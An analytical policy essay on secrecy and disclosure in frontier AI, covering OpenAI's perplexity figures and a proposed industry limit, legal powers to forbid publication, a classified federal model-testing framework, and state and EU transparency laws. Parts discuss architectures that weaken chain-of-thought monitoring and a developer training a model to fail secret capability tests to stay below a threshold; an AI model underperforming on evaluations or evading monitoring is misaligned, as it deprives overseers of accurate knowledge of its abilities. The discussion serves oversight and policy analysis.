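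The dismissals could discourage useful conversations even if OpenAI was right about all three people. Employees who don't know which conversation broke the rules will probably avoid permitted ones too, and Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders. He wants clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which OpenAI could write without revealing anything about the investigation. The three's letter also urged the company not to use the dismissals as a "pretext" for ending work with outside auditors, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. According to CBS News, the company agreed with the three that preserving the ability to monitor models needs an industry-wide commitment.

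### OpenAI publishes its pretraining figures

In November Pachocki published a measure that companies usually treat as a trade secret. His OpenAI essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well the model does this on text it has not seen, and lower is better. OpenAI measures it on a sample of its own code and reports the logarithm. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, a log-perplexity of L means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e⁻ᴸ.

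| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Capability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive written reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He proposed that companies agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing it would be a working successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

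Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a limit, and Pachocki lists several himself. Companies use different test data, nobody knows the lowest possible score, and the measure misses improvements made after pretraining. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress from reasoning models. Pachocki also says nobody could have known in advance which capabilities would appear at which score, so a company might cross a dangerous threshold before it knew where to set the limit.

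Microsoft followed with a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. The figure was directly comparable to OpenAI's because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data and divided text into tokens the same way. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that measurements from other companies were not available. Some commentators called on Anthropic to publish its own, arguing that such figures can't be very sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them.

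This resembles the start of unravelling, in which each disclosure makes other companies' silence look worse. But thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have had a legal reason to wait. It had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December, and shareholders might sue over a figure missing from its prospectus. A company with a poor score would also lose more by publishing than one with a good score, so OpenAI's willingness to publish doesn't show that every company could do so with little harm.

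### Why the motives are hard to separate

Pachocki could publish perplexity figures without explaining how OpenAI had achieved them. Architecture is harder to share safely. If OpenAI published the details of recurrent depth in Astra, rivals could use them to cut costs, which is a commercial reason for secrecy, and to build models that are harder to monitor, which is a safety reason. Yet outsiders need some of those details to argue against the technique before it spreads. OpenAI could truthfully say that its secrecy protected safety even if its only motive was to keep its lead.

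Some strong critics of the AI industry also want companies to guard their methods. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour an international halt to advanced AI development, and one of their research questions is how governments could promote strong security for "algorithmic secrets". A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same capabilities with less computing power, so publishing one could let many more groups develop dangerous capabilities.

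Developers can add that no company could let every employee decide which secrets are safe to share. If 1,000 people know a secret, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of wrongly deciding to disclose it, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will do so within a year. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. A confidentiality rule is a reasonable response, and a company can't easily exempt everyone who sincerely believes that disclosure would make the world safer.

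That is a good reason to keep the full design secret, but a weaker reason to withhold its consequences for safety. Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications. Companies could, for example, publish how much calculation a model can do between one readable token and the next, without explaining how it does it. Competitors would learn far less from that number than from the design. The general idea of looping was already public, and after The Information's report rivals had reason to think OpenAI considered it worth using. Pachocki's reassurance depended on how strictly OpenAI had limited the technique, and outsiders could not check that.

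## Laws that forbid publication

OpenAI keeps the design of Astra secret by choice, so a government that wanted to stop the company from publishing it would need a law. The United States has several laws that forbid publication, but Congress and successive presidents wrote most of them with nuclear weapons and military technology in mind.

Suppose Larch is an American company whose researchers invent a new training method. Training a model that could attack industrial control systems without human help used to cost $100 million, and with the new method it costs $2 million. Larch decides to publish the method, perhaps to impress customers, and NSA officials want to prevent it.

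### Restricted data

The strictest law is the Atomic Energy Act. Its category of restricted data covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for anything the government has declassified. Such information is secret from the moment it is created, without any official decision, so a physicist who designed a new warhead at home with her own money would hold restricted data. Mark and Scher point out that the rule also applies to university researchers.

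The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made data about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy secret automatically, so the government did not have to notice a dangerous discovery in time to classify it. Congress relaxed the act in 1954 to let companies see restricted data and build power stations, and to let officials declassify data that no longer posed an "undue risk".

It is a crime to communicate restricted data in order to injure the United States or help another country, but prosecutors rarely bring such cases. In 2008, for example, they charged Ben-Ami Kadish under espionage law, even though some of the about 150 documents he had passed to an Israeli agent contained restricted data. Officials often prefer to discipline a leaker quietly because a trial can expose more of the secret.

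The act doesn't cover Larch's method, which has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. But if the method also produced a model that could design a warhead, the design would probably be restricted data even though no human had written it, because the definition depends on the subject, not the author. The training method would be a harder case because a general technique for making models better at engineering, like a calculus textbook, has little to do with atomic weapons in particular.

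### Ordinary classification

Most government secrets fall under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has been given the authority to classify.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or produced it, or had someone produce it.
3. The information belongs to one of eight categories. These include weapons, intelligence methods, scientific matters relating to national security, and weaknesses in infrastructure.
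4. The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

An official who significantly doubts that information needs to be secret is supposed to leave it unclassified. Officials who do classify information must set a date or event that ends the secrecy. The default is ten years, but sensitive information can stay secret for up to 25, and some exceptions last longer. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They also may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security.

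Larch's method would easily meet three of the conditions. An official with the right authority could describe the damage, and the method seems to fit both the scientific and infrastructure categories. But Larch invented the method with its own money, so the government neither owns nor controls it. The result would be different if Larch had developed it under a Pentagon contract.

Larch could normally share a description of the method with the NSA without giving up control of it. The agency could then classify its own analysis, but Larch would remain free to publish. The situation may be similar for the discoveries about encryption that Matishak and Martin reported in December 2026. If the AI companies made those discoveries without government money or secret data, classification alone would not require the companies to keep them secret.

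### Patents, exports and research grants

The government can bar private inventors who apply for a patent from disclosing their inventions. Mark and Scher trace this power to a 1917 law. The current version is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which the Patent Office used against Davida and the Seattle engineers in 1978. The office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret.

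A secrecy order lasts for up to a year, but the Patent Office can renew it every year for as long as the agency says the national interest requires it. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation for the damage the order causes. This damage is difficult to prove because the inventor has to show what a product would have earned without the order. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that collects the Patent Office's figures, counted roughly 6,000 orders in force in the early 2020s.

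The act would cover Larch's method if Larch tried to patent it. AI companies can easily avoid the act by publishing a method without applying for a patent or by keeping it as a trade secret. The act therefore mostly restrains inventors who want to disclose their work and also hold exclusive rights to it.

Export controls cover information as well as goods. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may need a licence to share listed technology with a foreigner, even one in the same California office. But the rules mostly exempt fundamental research (research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely) and technology that its owner publishes without restriction. The exemptions are partly practical, because foreigners can read the same journals as Americans. They also avoid a constitutional problem, because requiring a licence to publish restricts speech.

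If the method were on the control list, Larch might need a licence to email it to one engineer in Shanghai, but not to post it online for anyone to read. Scientists can also lose the research exemption if they accept limits on publication for national security reasons, so a university that agreed to a voluntary review might then need licences to share the work with its own foreign students.

Under National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, agencies should either classify federally funded fundamental research or leave it unrestricted, unless a statute provides otherwise. They should decide before awarding the money, if possible. The directive was meant to prevent officials from discouraging publication without having to justify classification. The conditions introduced for biology grants in 2026 are in tension with this aim, because they can limit how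 researchers share unclassified results.

Together, these rules make the answer depend more on who found the method, and how, than on how dangerous it is:

| Who invented the method | Whether the government can forbid publication |
|---|---|
| Larch, with its own money and no patent application | Probably not |
| Larch, which has applied for a patent | Yes, with a secrecy order |
| A university, with an ordinary federal grant | Only by classifying the work, or under a statute or the terms of the grant |
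| A contractor on a classified military project | Yes |

### The hydrogen bomb article

Congress could pass a law to close the gap in the first row, but the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press would limit it. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court held that such orders are almost always unconstitutional, though it suggested exceptions, such as orders against publishing the sailing dates of troopships.

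In 1971 the government asked the courts to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, and lost, although the papers were classified. Mark and Scher conclude from this case that a court can block publication only if it is sure to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people. The phrase comes from an opinion by Justice Potter Stewart that only one other justice joined, so the test is less settled than its frequent repetition suggests. Still, the case shows that classification alone isn't enough for a court to stop a newspaper from publishing.

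The government did win an order eight years later, in 1979, against The Progressive, a small political magazine that planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews, but the government argued that it was still restricted data. The judge, Robert Warren, doubted that the article would enable a reader to build a bomb. He nevertheless forbade publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war, and that people killed in such a war could not exercise free speech.

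Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case from Morland's partly because the papers were historical and partly because the Atomic Energy Act specifically covered Morland's information. This suggests that a court considering AI secrecy would give more weight to a law Congress had written for that purpose than to a president's general claim of danger.

The order stayed in force for about six months. Then the Press Connection, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case and The Progressive published the article. No higher court decided whether Warren was right. Mark and Scher note that this remains the only case to address the constitutional status of information that is secret from creation.

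Both sides can claim the case supports them. A judge was willing to stop a publication that posed an extreme danger, even though the magazine's sources were public. But the order bound only one publisher, and the publicity around it encouraged others to look for the secret. Larch's rivals would have a stronger incentive to look than Hansen had, because they could make money from the method.

### Encryption code as speech

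Larch might publish a paper, the source code for the method, and the weights (trained parameters) of a model that used it. Courts would probably treat each differently.

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code. The government treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence. Bernstein sued, and a federal court held in 1996 that source code is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but its ruling did not cover object code, the version that a machine runs. The appeals court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the panel's decision isn't binding.

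Other courts have since accepted that code can express ideas, but have still let the government regulate what it does. In 2000 an appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider the code's functions when they weigh the government's interests. An engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software later argued that code is speech, but the court refused to dismiss the charges.

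Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights, which are machine instructions that nobody can read. If they are right, the government could restrict Larch's model weights more easily than its paper. But publishing the paper would do more lasting damage, because anyone with $2 million could use it to train a new model.

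### Whether Congress could classify AI research

Mark and Scher consider classification a sound way to restrict dangerous AI research and cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, but they find no existing law that would authorize such classification. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic or political importance. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden's 2023 order relied on, exists mainly to secure supplies for national defence, so it would be a poor basis for forbidding scientists to publish.

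They expect the test for prior restraint to be the harder problem. Writing in September 2025, they thought the government had no demonstration of AI's destructive potential comparable to a nuclear explosion. The government could now cite the attack on Hugging Face, but that attack did not cause irreparable harm or result from a published training method, so it only partly provides the missing demonstration.

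To block publication of Larch's method, the government would have to persuade a judge that somebody would read the paper, spend $2 million, train a model, attack a water plant and cause serious harm. Each step is plausible, but Larch's lawyers would say that the damage is neither direct nor immediate. The government could reply that Warren accepted a longer chain of events in 1979, since a reader of Morland's article would still have needed a nuclear industry to build a bomb. This is a good argument, but it rests on one trial judge's untested decision.

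A law that restricted the release of models might survive a legal challenge more easily. Courts generally expect a licensing scheme that affects speech to have clear standards, prompt decisions, and access to a judge, and they expect the government to bear the burden of justifying a refusal. Mark and Scher also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. A court that accepted this comparison could consider future harm from AI models without requiring it to be imminent.

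Even a valid law might work too slowly. Under ordinary procedures, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final review can take another 90 days. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. If recent lags hold, open-weight models would probably have caught up by then with today's best closed ones on cyber tasks. Once the rules existed, officials could classify individual findings faster, but they would need to revise the criteria as the technology changed. Congress could exempt such rules from the usual steps, and agencies can already skip public comment in emergencies or for military matters.

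Enforcement would also be harder than it was for nuclear research. Someone who learned a secret about bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium, but researchers can share an AI method and start testing it on a personal computer. Mark and Scher cite the classified documents about the war in Ukraine that Jack Teixeira leaked, which circulated on Discord in 2023, as evidence of how easily secrets now spread. Teixeira had a security clearance and knew the rules. A classification law for AI would have to reach thousands of researchers at companies and universities who have never had a clearance, and many of their competitors are abroad.

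A law is still possible despite these obstacles. The version most likely to survive would cover a short list of methods with a demonstrated link to mass harm, require a prompt hearing before a judge, and expire unless officials renewed it. It would apply to Larch's method only if that kind of method was already on the list when Larch found it, or if Larch told the government before publishing.

### Secret tests under Order 14409

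The US government has classified its own tests rather than companies' research. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

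The same order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model was covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it. The developer and the government would choose those partners together, to help protect critical infrastructure. The order does not require a licence to release a model.

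The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August, officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three people familiar with the discussions said there was no plan to publish it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Uninvited companies did not learn the rules, and outsiders could not tell whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

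There is a good case for hiding the tests themselves. A realistic test of hacking ability may contain working attacks on real systems, or flaws that only the NSA knows about. If Larch knew the exact problems, it could train its model to fail them and stay below the threshold. The government owns the tests and can describe the damage that disclosure would do, so the tests easily meet the conditions for classification.

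The case for hiding the definitions and procedure is much weaker. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute accepts secrecy for details that attackers could use, but sees no justification for withholding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed or failed because of its safety or because of its developer's relationship with the administration.

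Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to publicly release the AI model evaluation framework "baffling" and objected to regulating such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules", according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson defending the decision by saying that information being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

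The best argument for a secret threshold is that companies might deliberately build models that fall just below a published one, but participating companies can already ask whether a model meets the threshold. California publishes its computing threshold, although a threshold based on hacking ability might reveal more about what the NSA considers dangerous. The government could address this by publishing the procedure, the deadlines and a general definition, and keeping the exact scores in a classified annex.

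CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the outcome of a review or say whether one took place. Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but a company that had a worse experience could say nothing.

This continues an older arrangement. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for the federal government, access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The centre could therefore stop publishing evaluations of those models without breaking any promise to the public.

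### The lawsuit for the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, with certain exemptions. It sued four federal agencies in Washington on 1 September. The group called the framework a "secret de facto regulatory regime", as quoted in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026).

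The government produced 132 pages within two weeks. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The pages still showed that Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, took part in the discussions.

On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE (a clearinghouse for information about software flaws), the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The government answered on 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page.

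The government had to supply an index, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. It withheld the document under three exemptions, which protect properly classified information, information that another law requires or allows agencies to withhold, and privileged internal documents such as drafts and legal advice.

The classification claim may be valid for part of the document, such as any description of the NSA's threshold. It is harder to believe that all seven pages would damage national security if released, especially if company employees without security clearances have read them. The claim of privilege depends on whether the document is a draft, because agencies can generally protect the discussions that lead to a policy but not the policy they adopt. The White House said the framework was complete by 1 August, which suggests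 that a version dated 31 July was close to final. However, Forlini reported that the companies were reviewing a draft on 4 August.

A judge may have to decide these points. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. The framework was still unreleased on 13 October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions*, and apparently remained so in early December.

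### The June ban on foreign users

The government had already shown that it could restrict a model that worried it. In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed the order, it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic. The ban effectively took both models off the market, presumably because a company that serves millions of people online can't readily check their nationality.

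Forlini and the Center for American Progress both identify export controls as the legal tool, and the Center called this use of them unprecedented. The Commerce Department had previously advised cloud companies that letting foreigners use software remotely is not in itself an export, so Anthropic might have had grounds for a challenge. Instead, Anthropic worked with the government to strengthen the models' security, and both models were available again by early August.

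The ban restricted access to a product and did not forbid Anthropic to publish what it knew. But the ban shows a perverse effect of exempting published technology. Anthropic had kept the models' weights on its own servers, so access to the models could be restricted. If it had published the weights for anyone to download, the exemption would probably have applied, and a ban would have been useless in practice anyway.

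The episode also casts doubt on whether submitting models for review is voluntary. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required companies to get models approved without a statute, and the June order did not cite one. But a company that has seen the government shut down a rival's product may submit its next model for review even if the law doesn't require it. The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing". The same pressure gives companies a strong reason to keep the framework's details confidential if officials ask, even if no court would order them to.

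## What AI transparency laws allow developers to leave out

The White House's testing framework does not require anyone to tell the public anything. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require AI developers to publish some of what they know about the dangers of their models, but each law lets developers withhold some of this information.

### Four sets of rules

The three American acts share most of their wording. Each requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that sets out how it plans to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. California's act, SB 53, took effect first, on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency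 for large AI models* (2025).

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The first version required a developer to keep its full safety protocol for as long as the model was in use plus five years, and to send a redacted version to two state agencies (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). The draft also let those agencies ask for the full text, according to Hattingh's *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops all of these requirements and powers and copies California's redaction clause almost word for word. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can still make rules, which could require developers to submit their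 frameworks.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses California's redaction clause, but from 2028 it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor the unredacted version of everything they published under the act. A developer can require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises without taking notes. State officials receive only a redacted copy of the audit report, even if they ask for more.

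The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but the act doesn't require them to publish the assessments. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that partly fills this gap. Developers that sign its safety chapter give full safety documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and publish summaries where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the act.

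| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 |
| What developers publish | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report and a summary of it | Act: training-data summary. Code: summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary |
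| Grounds for leaving things out | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same | Code: keeping safeguards effective; sensitive commercial information |
| Must they describe and justify a cut? | Yes, as far as the reason for the cut allows | The same | The same | The code has no such rule for public summaries |
| Must they keep the full version? | What they cut, for 5 years | The same | The same; full audit report while a model is in use plus 5 years | Code: details of model evaluations, for 10 years after release |
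| Who can demand it? | The act names nobody | The act names nobody, but the new office could require frameworks by rule | The auditor | The AI Office, which receives full reports without asking |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the American acts, an attorney general could probably obtain the full text with ordinary investigative powers or in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation. Smaller frontier developers also have to follow the redaction clause, but the fines in all three acts apply only to large developers.

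According to AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, the act also has an exception outside its redaction clause: it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. If a Pentagon contract forbade Larch to discuss its model's hacking ability, Larch could argue that it was free to leave the subject out of its California report entirely.

### Removing a dangerous score

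Suppose a developer called Larch is about to release a model that can attack water plants. In Larch's tests, the model took control of 14 of 20 simulated plants without human help. Larch wants to publish its risk assessment without that number.

In California, SB 53 requires Larch to publish a summary of the assessment and its results, but doesn't define "summary". Larch could write only that the model had crossed the company's threshold for dangerous hacking ability and that the company had added safeguards. This is arguably a summary of the result, and because Larch would have redacted nothing, it wouldn't have to tell readers that a number is missing. The main limit is the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which Larch could violate by writing that the model had "limited success" against industrial systems.

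If Larch publishes the whole assessment with the number blacked out, it has to explain the redaction and keep a record of the number, and the redaction must be necessary to protect one of the listed interests. Public safety is a fairly weak justification, because knowing the score wouldn't help anyone attack a water plant, although it might tell a criminal which model was worth stealing. Larch could more easily claim a trade secret, because the score shows rivals how far ahead Larch is. Developers therefore have a reason to write a vague summary instead, since it brings fewer duties than an open redaction.

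New York's rules would lead to the same result from January. The RAISE Act requires a developer to describe its framework "in detail", but the framework covers how Larch tests its models. The scores go in the transparency report, which only has to summarize them. The new office could use its rulemaking power to require more.

Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, to help people verify claims about models. From 2028, the auditor could see the 14 that Larch blacked out and report that doing so broke the redaction rules. The auditor would have less to object to if Larch had written a vague summary instead, because the act allows summaries.

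If Larch had signed the European code, it would have to give the AI Office a model report containing the score by the time it released the model. It could withhold only what national security law required it to withhold. The public summary needs only a high-level description of the results. Larch could leave out the score if publishing it would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It wouldn't have to disclose the omission, so European readers might not know that there was a score.

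If Larch had not signed, the AI Office could request the assessment under the act itself and fine Larch for refusing or giving a misleading answer. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

### What counts as a trade secret

Larch's easiest excuse for leaving something out in all three states is that the information is a trade secret. Under both US federal and EU law, information qualifies as long as the owner took reasonable measures to protect it and its secrecy has economic value.

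Hattingh points out that almost any information can meet these conditions. At an AI company, this could include architecture, training data, the amount of computing used, business plans and research ideas. It could even include the fact that the company has achieved a particular capability, if the company guards that fact and rivals would benefit from knowing it.

The trade-secret definition suits lawsuits between competitors. If an engineer takes Larch's training method to a rival, the court has to decide whether the method was secret and whether the secrecy was worth money, but not whether the public would be safer if everyone had the method. A transparency law has to settle that last question, and the trade-secret test provides no way to do so.

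Suppose an AI developer discovers that a safety test used across the industry fails to detect dangerous models. Knowledge of what doesn't work can be a trade secret, and this finding has commercial value because rivals who don't know about it will keep spending money on the test. Their ignorance benefits the developer but endangers everyone else. Instructions for attacking a water plant may have no value to a competitor, so they might not be a trade secret. The statutes can still let developers withhold them, but only because legislators added public safety as a separate ground.

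### Whether the exception could defeat the laws

Hattingh thinks trade secrets could undermine the transparency laws in two ways. The first involves honest redactions. If a developer invents a cheap new way to test for dangerous capabilities, and a competitor could reconstruct it from its basic premise, the developer could lawfully black out the entire procedure. Outsiders could then not judge whether the test was any good.

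Developers can also withhold information that may not be a trade secret. Companies often learn whether something qualifies only when they dispute it in court. Until then, a developer that wants to hide something for a worse reason can call it a trade secret, and under these laws the claim stands unless someone challenges it.

Hattingh would forbid trade-secret redactions of anything the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact such material for public safety or national security, and the law could explicitly protect model weights. He would also give the state a procedure for contesting redactions. The limit on trade-secret redactions has precedents. A California statute denies trade-secret protection to certain health and safety data, and Pennsylvania can require disclosures about storage tanks that affect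 public health even if they reveal a trade secret.

Developers can reply that they would then write less down. They draft their own frameworks and risk assessments, so a company that expected to lose a secret by describing it could describe it vaguely or avoid the research that would produce it. They can also reply that a rival in a country where Larch can't sue would no longer need to steal the method, because it could read it on Larch's website.

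The second reply is persuasive for methods and a company's security details, but much less so for results, because nobody can copy a model by learning that it took over 14 plants out of 20. The first reply also applies to results, so Hattingh's rule would probably not be enough by itself. Developers can already satisfy these laws with a summary, so a legislature that wanted scores disclosed would have to require it explicitly.

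Legislators also have a constitutional reason to protect trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and trade secrets can be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a company had given a federal agency pesticide data. The Supreme Court held that disclosing data the agency had promised to keep secret could be a taking, but that disclosing data submitted after the promise ended would not be, because the company could no longer reasonably expect secrecy when it submitted the data.

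A federal appeals court went further in 2002, when it struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients. Nobody had explicitly promised the tobacco companies secrecy, but the court thought the companies could expect it because the law had long allowed it. Hattingh therefore wants legislatures to limit the trade-secret exception before AI companies can say they have relied on it for years.

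### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, contains no trade-secret exception. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 but also covers systems released since the start of 2022.

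Elon Musk's company xAI sued three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). According to Goodwin (2026), xAI mainly claims that the law takes its property without compensation by making it disclose trade secrets to the public. To support this claim, xAI argued that developers invest heavily in finding good data because a model's performance depends on the quality and uniqueness of its data. xAI also claimed that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

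xAI made its property claim in two forms, which Hattingh (2026) examines separately in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*. The first is that California is taking its trade secrets outright, as it might take land for a road. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won such a claim over trade secrets. The second is that the law damages the secrets so badly that it amounts to a taking. To decide the second claim, a court would weigh the economic damage, the law's public purpose, and whether xAI could reasonably have expected secrecy when it developed the information.

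Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would do much damage. If xAI has invented a rule for filtering data, it can say that it filters its data without disclosing the rule. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their summaries, which suggests that the requirement is bearable, though xAI may have more to lose. xAI's case is stronger for its older systems. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, but a company that offered a product in 2023 can't undo that choice.

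On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but xAI had to show that it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) rightly stresses that the judge did not rule the law constitutional.

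It is hard for a company in xAI's position to convince a judge that a summary would reveal valuable secrets without disclosing those secrets in the process. But American courts can read sensitive evidence in private, so xAI could have offered more specific evidence.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

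Those precedents are mixed. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report other indirect emissions and the financial risks of climate change. The court could similarly uphold part of AB 2013 and block the rest.

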